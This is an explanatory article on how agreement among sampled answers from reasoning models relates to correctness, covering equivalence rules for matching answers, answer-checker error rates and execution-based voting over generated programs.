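# Agreement among sampled answers from reasoning models: what consensus and unanimity show about correctness

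## Sampling several answers and deciding which ones agree

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, usually because its developers rewarded chains that ended in a correct answer. Some models can answer with or without this chain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied the open Qwen3 models, in which a flag turns the chain on or off without changing the weights.

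A reasoning model asked the same question several times will produce different chains of reasoning and often more than one final answer. A common approach is to return the most frequent answer and treat the size of its lead as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also lists using the count to decide how many samples to draw, when to route a question to another model, and when to abstain from answering. All of these uses require deciding whether two answers are the same, which software usually does without showing the user.

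### Temperature and self-consistency

At each step the network gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and there is no other serious candidate, the sampler picks the first one 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 100%, and always picking it is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature the sampler may pick a different token, and one different token early in a long chain can change the method, the mistakes and the result. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. For example, a "top-p" of 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. From here on, a *sample*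 is one complete response drawn at a non-zero temperature.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variation into a method. They prompted a model with worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled $m$ responses instead of taking the greedy one, then threw away the chains and kept the answer $a$ that occurred most often:

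$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

They describe this as a majority vote, but the formula selects the answer with the largest count, the *plurality answer*, which may have only three votes out of eight. They hypothesised that this would work because a problem has many routes to its one right answer, while faulty chains are less likely to end at the same wrong one. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for the response gave 74.1%, no improvement over the plain count. The procedure has hardly changed since, though PaLM is long out of date.

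### Agreement and three measures of correctness

Samples with matching answers form a *cluster*. *Agreement* is the share of samples in the largest cluster, or $C = n_{\text{maj}}/K$ in Ding's notation for $K$ samples, and *unanimity* is agreement of 100%. Neither measure needs an answer key, so people use them on questions whose answers they do not know. How much a given level of agreement means depends on the question. On a four-option test, the largest cluster always holds at least a quarter of the valid answers, so 40% agreement means little, but on a contest with integer answers from 0 to 999, reaching 40% takes more than random guessing.

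Correctness does need a key, and three measures of it are easy to confuse:

- *pass@k* asks whether at least one of $k$ samples is correct. It comes from code generation, where a person or a test suite can pick out the program that works.
- Plurality correctness asks whether the most common answer is correct, which is what a user of a voting system actually receives.
- *pass^k*, read "pass hat k", asks whether all $k$ samples are correct. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced it to measure reliability.

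The table below applies them to four invented questions, each with the correct answer 12 and eight samples.

| Question | Eight samples | Agreement | At least one correct | Plurality correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ×8 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 12 ×3, 15 ×2, 9 ×2, 6 ×1 | 37.5% | yes | yes | no |
| C | 15 ×4, 12 ×3, 9 ×1 | 50% | yes | no | no |
| D | 15 ×8 | 100% | no | no | no |
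| Share of questions | | | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The same 32 samples score 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on how they are scored. Questions B and C each have three correct samples, and voting gets B right and C wrong only because the wrong answers to B differ from one another, while most of the wrong answers to C are 15. Nobody could distinguish A from D by their votes without the answer key.

With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, pass@k and pass^k have simple estimators for any $k$ up to $n$:

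$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For question B and $k = 2$, the estimators give 64% and 11%. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 61%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that it consistently underestimates. Plurality correctness can't be calculated from $c$ alone because it also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The estimators also assume exchangeable trials, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains as requiring that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, an agent that issues a refund on its first attempt faces a different task on its second.

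The gap between the measures remains wide on current models. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 tasks in which an agent fills in an auditor's workpaper. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single runs but passed all eight runs on only 44% of the tasks. If every run had an independent 69% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight on about 5% of the tasks. Its successes are concentrated on particular tasks, so the 69% average describes few tasks well.

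Two further statistics measure how well agreement works as a confidence score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by score and averages the gap between the score and the share of correct answers in each group. If ECE is 0, answers with 80% agreement, for example, are correct 80% of the time.

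### Rules for counting two answers as the same

Taking a vote over those audit workpapers requires first deciding when two spreadsheets match. Wang and colleagues noted that self-consistency applies only where the answers come from a fixed set, unless someone supplies a way to tell whether two free-form answers agree. Such a test is an *equivalence rule*. For programs, the usual rule compares their outputs on test inputs. For answers to reasoning questions, several kinds of rule are in use.

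In string matching, the simplest method, a program extracts the final answer from each response and compares the answers character by character. With normalisation, the program first strips spaces and typesetting commands, reads fractions and decimals as numbers, or passes both expressions to a computer-algebra system that checks whether they are equal.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is one half, and eight samples give "1/2" three times, "0.5" three times and "50%" twice. String matching produces three clusters, with the top two tied. A numeric rule that converts fractions and decimals but not percentages gives 75% agreement, and one that also converts percentages gives unanimity. The choice of rule can also change which answer wins. If the samples were "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice, "50%" once and a wrong "2" three times, string matching would return 2, although five of the eight samples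 gave one half.

Answer-matching tools in daily use treat percent signs differently. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested three software configurations on percent-sign variants of answers. One accepted every variant, and the other two accepted none. The test had only 20 cases, and Xin considers the result an undocumented design difference, not a defect. That seems fair, because the right rule depends on the question. If a question asks for a percentage, a bare "0.5" may mean half of one per cent.

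Leniency can also cause errors by treating different answers as the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues kept the first number after the words "The answer is", which did no harm because their problems had single numerical answers. But suppose that, for the equation $x^2 = 4$, five samples end with "The answer is x = 2" and three with "The answer is x = 2 or x = -2". Only the three are right, but the same extractor would reduce all eight samples to 2 and produce a unanimous vote for an incomplete solution. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even Math-Verify, a more elaborate and widely used answer checker from the company Hugging Face, may give incorrect results on problems with multiple answers.

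| Eight samples | Equivalence rule | Clusters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2" ×3, "0.5" ×3, "50%" ×2 | string match | 3, 3, 2 | 37.5% |
| | fractions and decimals as numbers | 6, 2 | 75% |
| | the same, with percent signs | 8 | 100% |
| "x = 2" ×5, "x = 2 or x = -2" ×3 | string match | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| | first number only | 8 | 100% |

Neither strict nor lenient matching gives the right result in both examples. Lenient matching correctly finds a consensus in the upper example that strict matching misses, but it also finds one in the lower example where none exists.

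Answers in ordinary sentences need a rule about meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. A small classifier reads the pair in both orders and labels each order as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the answers share a cluster only if both labels are entailment. The context matters: "Paris." on its own implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence. From the probability $p(c)$ of each cluster $c$ they compute the *semantic entropy*,

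$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

which is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the meanings spread. Their own example has "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Taken as three separate strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. With the first two in one cluster it drops to 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. It has nothing to work with when a model repeats one wrong answer in every sample.

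The classifier itself makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that its verdicts were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. These errors matter more for a group than for a single pair. Confirming that eight samples are unanimous takes at least seven comparisons, and if each independently had a 95.5% chance of being right, all seven would be right only about 72% of the time. Independence is a simplification, but it is clear enough that mutual entailment tends to miss real unanimity. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they put the information in a different order. Other ways of grouping have not clearly done better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025)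 compared an entailment classifier, a language model and a method based on numerical representations of sentences with groupings made by a person. On three measures of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ran from 0.60 to 0.89, and no method led on all three.

The remaining option is to ask a language model, known as a judge, whether two answers are the same. A judge can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" match, which *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives as a hard case for hand-written rules. However, the wording of an answer can also mislead a judge into accepting a false match.

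An equivalence rule should be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Rules used in practice often fail this requirement. For example, a rule that ignores differences of up to one part in 10,000 matches 10,000 with 10,001, and 10,001 with 10,002, but not 10,000 with 10,002. The clusters then depend on the order in which the program compares the samples.

### How often answer-matching tools are wrong

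Most of the measurements come from research on training, where these tools compare a model's answer with a reference answer. A vote compares samples with one another, so the measured error rates apply only roughly. The direction of the errors matters most. Rejecting a true match splits a cluster and makes agreement look too low, while accepting a false match merges clusters and makes agreement look too high. False matches are worse for anyone who relies on unanimity, because a split vote at least gives them a reason to check the answer.

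Rule-based tools err mostly by treating equivalent answers as different. Xin's audit paired answers with rewrites that preserve their meaning by construction, so every rejection is an error and no human has to adjudicate. The four configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the pairs, and two configurations of Math-Verify reached opposite verdicts on 49.9% of them. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after a correctly typeset one half was enough for a rejection. Models produce such variants less often than the audit did, so these figures show how fragile the tools are, not how often they fail in practice.

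The problem is only somewhat milder on real model outputs. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on maths answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and on general science questions fewer than 60%. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder questions whose answers come in less standard forms. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in *TinyV* were correct.

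Rule-based tools sometimes merge different answers. One of the four configurations in Xin's audit used the tolerance of one part in 10,000 described above. Whenever it returned a verdict, it rejected answers that were off by one if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them if the reference was 10,000 or more. Under that rule, a mixture of 10,000 and 10,001 would count as unanimous.

Language-model judges tend to err towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Some judges even approve responses with no content. When Llama-3-70B was given single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of an answer, it approved them 80.6% of the time on average. The survey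 also includes a scoring model that errs the other way, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Strong judges can do well on the narrow task of matching answers. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

More samples do not average these errors away. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) drew eight responses to each of about 25,000 maths prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on responses to the same prompt. By the usual formula for clustered data, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompts and not from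 the checker. But answers sampled for the same question tend to have the same form, so a tool that misreads that form will misread it repeatedly.

The same study compared the rules with human labels on 5,556 responses, deliberately chosen to include many disputed cases. Exact string matching was right on 75.9%, and a version that ignores spacing and typesetting was right on 89.5%. Numeric comparison returned a verdict on only 31% of the responses, but was right on 98.2% of those.

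Rules and models tend to err in opposite directions when judging answers, so it makes sense to combine them. Huang and colleagues applied rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a model. This increased the share of correct answers that were accepted by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. For a vote, it also takes little effort to count the clusters twice, once strictly and once leniently, and to read the raw answers wherever the two counts differ.

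### What a claim of unanimity has to state

Three studies of agreement define "all the samples agreed" in three different ways. For example, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as self-consistent only if all the samples agree with each other and with the greedy answer.

| Study | Samples per question | Temperature | What counts as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
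| Tan and colleagues | 15, plus the greedy answer | 0.5 | mutual entailment |
| Althoubi | 8 | 0.6 | exact match after normalisation |
| Ding | 50 | 1.0 | same option letter or integer |

These settings affect how often the samples are unanimous. If a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.95 on each independent draw, eight samples will be unanimous 66% of the time, fifteen 46% of the time and fifty only 8% of the time. Lowering the temperature raises all three figures without making the model any more likely to be right. Anyone reporting unanimity therefore has to give the number of samples, the temperature and other sampler settings such as top-p.

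It also has to name the exact model version and the prompt. Ding used 265,000 samples collected by 53 people who wrote their own prompts and did not log which snapshot of GPT-4.1 they used. That information can't be recovered, so Ding had to repeat part of the comparison on a dated snapshot to check that the pattern held. For the equivalence rule, a name such as "Math-Verify" is not enough, because two configurations of that library disagree on half of the test pairs. Gupta and Joshi recommend giving the tool's version, extraction settings and coverage.

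The last item, the treatment of unparseable answers, is the easiest to forget. Some chains reach the token limit before giving an answer, and some end with an option that the test does not offer. Suppose six samples answer C and two break off. Dropping the two gives agreement of 100%, and counting them as dissent gives 75%. If software gives every failure the same blank label, the blanks are counted as matching answers and can win the vote on a hard question. In Althoubi's data, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a four-option test, but exactly four remained once the analysis excluded responses that matched no option. Althoubi's remedy is to report the answer rate, the share of samples that yielded a usable answer, beside every accuracy figure. A claim of unanimity needs the answer rate just as much, to distinguish eight matching answers from six matching answers and two unreadable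 ones.

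## Grouping programs by their output on test inputs

A program has no final answer that software could extract and compare. Exact string matching would put almost every program in its own cluster, because two correct programs may share almost no text if, for example, one sorts a list and the other loops over it. Similar text is not a reliable sign of similar behavior either, since a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single character.

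More careful comparisons of the text do not help much. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, parsed each program into a syntax tree, renamed the variables consistently, removed the documentation and grouped programs whose trees matched. They used 50 programs per task from each of three Gemini models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The largest group was right on 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% of the tasks. Taking the first program that parsed did at least as well for every model, with 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%.

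Grouping programs by the similarity of their code does slightly better than taking a single program, and comparing what the programs do helps more. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew ten programs per problem from each of seven open models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Averaged over the models, a single program was right 56.5% of the time. Grouping by similarity gave 57.4% with a measure of code overlap and 58.7% with embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. Methods that compared what the programs did reached 61% to 65%. Always choosing a correct program when there was one would have given 70.4%.

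### Why equivalence has no general test

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every valid input. No program can decide equivalence for every pair, because such a program could also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. To check whether a program Q stops, it could compare a program that runs Q and then returns 0 with one that returns 0 immediately. These two are equivalent exactly when Q stops.

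A time limit removes this obstacle, because a program that runs too long counts as failed. But there are still too many possible inputs to check them all. One LiveCodeBench problem takes a list of 1 to 13 whole numbers between -9 and 9, which allows about 44 quadrillion lists.

Cho and colleagues search for an input on which two programs differ instead of trying every input. Their tool runs both programs on symbols in place of numbers, collects the conditions under which each path through the code applies, and uses a solver to look for a valid input that produces different outputs. If the solver finds none within 15 seconds for each condition it checks, the tool puts the two programs in the same cluster, though they may still differ on an input that the search missed. On the problem with the short lists, all ten sampled programs passed the examples in the problem statement. The solver then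 found that the list [0, 0, -1] made one program return 0 and another return 1. The tool grouped the ten programs into four clusters, and all seven programs in the largest were correct.

### From samples to execution signatures

Most methods skip the solver and just run the programs. The version that Jiang and colleagues call SemanticVote works as follows:

1. Sample 50 programs at a temperature of 0.8 and remove any that do not parse.
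2. Ask the model for 50 test inputs. Nobody has to know the correct outputs, which are usually much harder to produce than the inputs.
3. Run every program on every input in an isolated process, stopping each run after five seconds.
4. For each program, record the list of outputs and errors. This list is its *execution signature*.
5. Put programs with identical signatures in the same cluster.
6. Return the shortest program from the largest cluster whose members ran without errors, or from the largest cluster overall if every cluster has errors.

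The 2,500 runs per problem took 10 to 30 seconds, compared with 90 to 700 seconds for model inference. Comparing outputs still requires a rule for which ones count as the same, as it does with written answers. SemanticVote rounds decimals to six places and compares error types but not error messages.

Here is an invented example with four programs that should return the largest number in a non-empty list:

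| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [-5, -2] | [ ] (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls the built-in maximum | 3 | -2 | ValueError |
| B: sorts the list and takes the last item | 3 | -2 | IndexError |
| C: starts from the first item and keeps the larger | 3 | -2 | IndexError |
| D: starts from 0 and keeps the larger | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All the programs give the same output on the first input. The second input reveals a bug in D, which fails on any list of negative numbers. The third input breaks the rules of the task and causes a problem explained below.

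### AlphaCode, MBR-Exec and CodeT

The idea dates from 2022, when three groups published versions of it. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, discarded programs that failed the example tests, ran the rest on model-generated inputs, and grouped those with identical outputs.

MBR-Exec, by Freda Shi and colleagues, dispenses with clusters. Its name comes from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, where the loss here is disagreement with the other samples. In its "soft" form, it picks the program $c$ whose outputs $o_k(c)$ match those of the other programs most often, counted input by input:

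$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{c' \neq c} \sum_{k} \mathbb{1}\big(o_k(c) = o_k(c')\big)$$

The "hard" form credits only pairs of programs that match on every input, which amounts to choosing the largest cluster. In *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues later used minimum Bayes risk as a common framework for generating and ranking programs.

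*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same model write both the programs and complete tests, each with an input and its expected output. Some of these tests are wrong, so CodeT also uses the programs to judge the tests. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6, while a third program passes four tests and scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore chooses one of the first two programs, whereas counting passed tests alone would have chosen the third.

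With 100 samples per task from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% for a single program to 65.8%. A replication of AlphaCode's clustering on the same samples reached 55.1%. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) repurposes the mutual scoring to discard invalid tests.

CodeT's advantage over plain clustering depends on how many of the tests are correct. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *CoSPlay*, using four contest benchmarks and 16 programs per problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, only 14.6% of the model's tests were correct, and clustering scored 24.4% to CodeT's 22.9%. With the 14B model, 32.4% of the tests were correct, and CodeT was slightly ahead, at 34.3% to 33.8%.

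### Whether wrong programs scatter

All these methods assume that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and also assume that the programs and tests are sampled independently. But independently sampled programs and tests can still share errors. If a model misreads a task, it can write a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes.

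Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, turn the assumption into a theorem. If two wrong programs give the same output on a single test with probability at most $p$, then with $n$ programs and $|T|$ tests the largest cluster is correct with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - n^2 p^{|T|}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the sample holds too few correct programs. For 50 programs and $p = 0.5$, twenty tests push the last term down to 0.2%. At $p = 0.9$, it takes 103 tests to get below 5%. If two programs share the same misreading, $p$ is 1 and no number of tests helps. The exponent also treats matches on different tests as independent, although programs that share a bug will match on many tests at once. In addition, Wu and colleagues record only whether a program passes each test, so two programs that return different wrong outputs look the same.

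On average, the assumption holds fairly well. Hu and colleagues found that wrong programs from the Qwen2.5 models mostly formed clusters of one or two, and that accuracy rose steadily with cluster size. The exceptions tend to occur on the same problems. In the main experiment of Jiang and colleagues, SemanticVote chose a wrong program over a correct one 119 times, but on only 52 different problems, and it made this error on 34 of them in at least two configurations. The largest cluster in these cases held an average of 25.6 of the 50 programs, so about half the programs often shared the same wrong behaviour.

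*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing a program by its agreement with other samples to choosing it by the generated tests it passes. If a model's samples reflect its beliefs about the task, the share of programs that behave like $c$ and the share of generated test suites that $c$ passes both estimate the probability that $c$ is right. A model is "code-test calibrated" if the two shares are equal, and choosing by either should then work equally well. In an experiment with three open models on three benchmarks, using ten programs and ten test suites per task, choosing by tests passed consistently beat choosing by agreement. For GPT-OSS-120B on quantum-programming tasks, a random program was right 42.0% of the time, compared with 47% to 48% for programs chosen by agreement and 54.1% for those chosen by the better of two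 ways of counting passed tests.

Agreement among programs therefore misses information that the same model can supply through tests. The comparison somewhat understates how well agreement works, because it used pass/fail results and so treated different wrong outputs as matching. The theory also concerns only the model's beliefs, so even a perfectly calibrated model could be confidently wrong about what the user wanted.

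Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether wrong programs behave differently from one another. Qwen3-235B-Instruct revised its programs and tests over ten rounds, with feedback from each run. By the end, successive programs for tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard behaved alike about 73% of the time, but only 33% of the programs were correct. Both programs in a pair can be correct at most 33% of the time, so in at least 40% of pairs the programs agreed although one or both were wrong. Wrong programs on these tasks therefore often behaved alike, though agreement was probably higher than it would be among independent samples, because each program built on feedback from earlier rounds.

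### Input quality and voting rules

To find out which part of the procedure matters most, Jiang and colleagues tested 18 configurations with 50 programs per task. The configurations combined three preview Gemini models, three levels of thinking and two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and the 378 Python tasks of MBPP+. In each configuration, they compared SemanticVote with MBR-Exec and with weighted voting, which weights each program by the share of inputs it handles without an error.

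SemanticVote showed no statistically significant difference from either of the other two rules in any configuration, and it never differed from weighted voting by more than 0.79 percentage points.

The source of the test inputs mattered more. The researchers varied only this source, using fixed pools of 100 programs on HumanEval+. The best source was a two-step prompt in which the model first lists kinds of input, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and then writes concrete examples of each. With weighted voting on Gemini 3 Flash, this prompt scored 97.9%, compared with 95.8% for inputs requested directly, 89.4% for random inputs and 86.6% for the few examples in the task description. The 11.3-point gap between best and worst was the largest in the experiment. The number of inputs mattered less. In a separate test on the same model, five well-chosen inputs scored 95.1%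 and fifty scored 97.0%.

Good test inputs can come from coverage-guided fuzzing as well as from a language model. This kind of fuzzing repeatedly changes inputs and saves those that reach new parts of the code. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method that, with 18 programs per problem, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 40.9% to 54.4% on one release of LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 nano's from 88.5% to 91.2%. The random inputs in the Gemini experiment lacked this guidance, so their poor results are not evidence against fuzzing in general.

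The finding about voting rules may not carry over to harder tasks. In the Gemini study, SemanticVote failed to choose an available correct program on an average of only 1.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 2.7% of MBPP+ tasks, so the choice of rule could make little difference. Menet and colleagues worked on harder problems and found that soft scores, which give partial credit, generally beat hard scores, which do not. On the quantum tasks, for example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 54.1% when the rule counted the share of individual tests passed and 48.5% when it counted only suites passed in full.

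### Invalid inputs

Generated inputs can break the rules of the task, and a correct program may crash on them. In the invented example above, the empty list makes all three correct programs raise errors, while the faulty program D returns 0. Methods differ in how they treat such errors.

A common version of majority voting drops every program that fails on any input, which would leave only D. Jiang and colleagues use this version as a baseline, and Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*. SemanticVote records errors in its signatures but prefers error-free clusters, so it would also select D. MBR-Exec gives B and C six matches each, A five and D three, so it picks a correct program. Hu and colleagues treat an error as missing evidence and compare two programs only on inputs that both handled, which puts A, B and C in one group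 again. He and colleagues do much the same.

| Treatment of errors | Method | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| drop the program | all-or-nothing voting, Launer and colleagues | D (wrong) |
| record the error, prefer error-free clusters | SemanticVote | D (wrong) |
| record the error, count matches input by input | MBR-Exec | B or C (correct) |
| ignore inputs on which either program failed | Hu and colleagues, He and colleagues | A, B or C (correct) |

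Ignoring errors creates a problem too, because a program that crashes on nearly every input conflicts with almost no other program. Hu and colleagues therefore rank clusters by the number of matching valid outputs instead of the number of programs. Cho and colleagues avoid many invalid inputs by giving the solver any limits stated in the problem.

In the Gemini study, the best execution-based rule beat all-or-nothing voting in every configuration, by 19 to 52 points. Invalid inputs also explain this result. All-or-nothing voting runs the programs too, and under the published rules it chooses from the same cluster as SemanticVote whenever at least one program finishes without an error. Almost all of the gap between all-or-nothing voting and SemanticVote must therefore come from tasks on which every program failed on some input and all-or-nothing voting returned nothing. Returning any program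 that parsed in those cases would have closed most of the gap.

### Voting compared with a single program

A fairer comparison is with a single program. Jiang and colleagues include a column called "Best-of-N", which sounds like a selection method but is simply the first program that parsed. These are the results on MBPP+, in per cent:

| Gemini model and thinking level | First valid program | All-or-nothing vote | Weighted vote | SemanticVote |
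|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro, low | 96.8 | 77.2 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, medium | 95.8 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| 3.1 Pro, high | 95.2 | 74.6 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| 3 Flash, low | 95.5 | 59.5 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| 3 Flash, medium | 92.6 | 51.3 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| 3 Flash, high | 92.9 | 52.9 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, low | 91.0 | 39.4 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| 3.1 Flash Lite, medium | 91.8 | 41.0 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
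| 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 91.5 | 42.6 | 92.1 | 91.5 |

SemanticVote beat the first valid program in two of the nine rows, tied in two and lost in five, so using 50 programs and 2,500 test runs per task gave no overall benefit. On HumanEval+ the differences ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.8, though that comparison is less exact because the study reused one set of first programs for all three thinking levels. Voting made little difference because the programs hardly disagreed. They formed only 1.2 to 1.5 clusters per task on average, and the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs.

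Voting can help more when a model often produces the right program but also many wrong ones. Launer and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench with 64 programs per problem. Their method, functional majority voting, removes programs that fail on any input and then applies the soft MBR-Exec formula to the rest. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a single program was right 30.8% of the time, and the program chosen by voting was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved more than half of the possible gain.

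That result depends on unusually good inputs. To separate the effect of voting from the effect of input quality, the experiment used the benchmark's test inputs and withheld only the correct outputs. Those inputs are valid and come from the tests that decide whether a program is correct, so the all-inputs filter did no harm. Someone with a new problem would have to generate inputs, and the Gemini results suggest that both the filter and the vote would then do worse.

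Launer and colleagues compared their method with two others on the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for which a single program was right 37.7% of the time. One of the others, GenCluster, was right 52.7% of the time. Samadi and colleagues (2025) used GenCluster to reach gold-medal level on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. It also groups programs by their behaviour, but then has a language model judge the clusters against each other in a tournament instead of choosing the largest. Functional majority voting performed about as well or better without the extra model calls.

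The other method, at 48.1%, is called "semantic voting" but is unrelated to SemanticVote. Chunyang Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed it for open-ended tasks whose answers can't be checked by running them. It converts each response into an embedding and picks the one with the highest average similarity to the rest, without running any programs. Because the methods share a name and both first authors have the surname Jiang, a reported gain from "semantic voting" could refer to either.

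## Differences between programs that the tests do not show

Programs with the same execution signature gave the same outputs on the tested inputs, but they may behave differently on others, even when the cluster is unanimous. A cluster containing programs that do differ is a *false equivalence*. Among written answers, false equivalence usually comes from a lenient matching rule, but among programs it occurs even under the strictest comparison of outputs when no tested input reveals the difference.

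### Ten programs and a tied list

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the most frequent element of a list, and a model writes ten programs. All ten count correctly, but when several values tie for the highest count, six programs return the one that appears first in the list and four return the smallest.

| Input | Six programs (first to appear) | Four programs (smallest) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
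| [4, 7, 7] | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| [5, 2, 9, 5] | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| [1, 3, 3, 1] | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| [3, 1, 1, 3] | 3 | 1 | 6, 4 |

On inputs without ties, all ten programs fall in one cluster. Even an input with a tie may not separate them, because in [1, 3, 3, 1] the value 1 is both the first to appear and the smallest. Adding [3, 1, 1, 3] splits the cluster six to four.

All ten programs did what the user asked, because "most frequent element" leaves ties open. Python's developers changed how the standard `statistics.mode` function handles ties in version 3.8, from raising an error to returning the first of the tied values. But if the user had added "and the smallest one if there is a tie", the six programs in the larger cluster would be wrong, and a vote would return one of them. The six-to-four split measures how often the model's programs followed each reading of the request. Only the user can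 say which reading is right, and an easy way to ask is to show them [3, 1, 1, 3] with its two possible outputs.

Some studies, such as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026), consider only tasks with a single correct behaviour. Real requests are seldom guaranteed to have only one.

### The chance that random tests miss a difference

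If two programs give different outputs on a share $q$ of inputs, one random input misses the difference with probability $1-q$, and $m$ independent random inputs all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^m$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $m = 50$, this is about 0.61, so two programs that differ on one input in a hundred will more often than not have the same signature after 50 tests. A 95% chance of telling them apart requires 299 tests. If 50 random tests show no difference, they rule out (at 95% confidence) only differences that affect more than about 6% of inputs.

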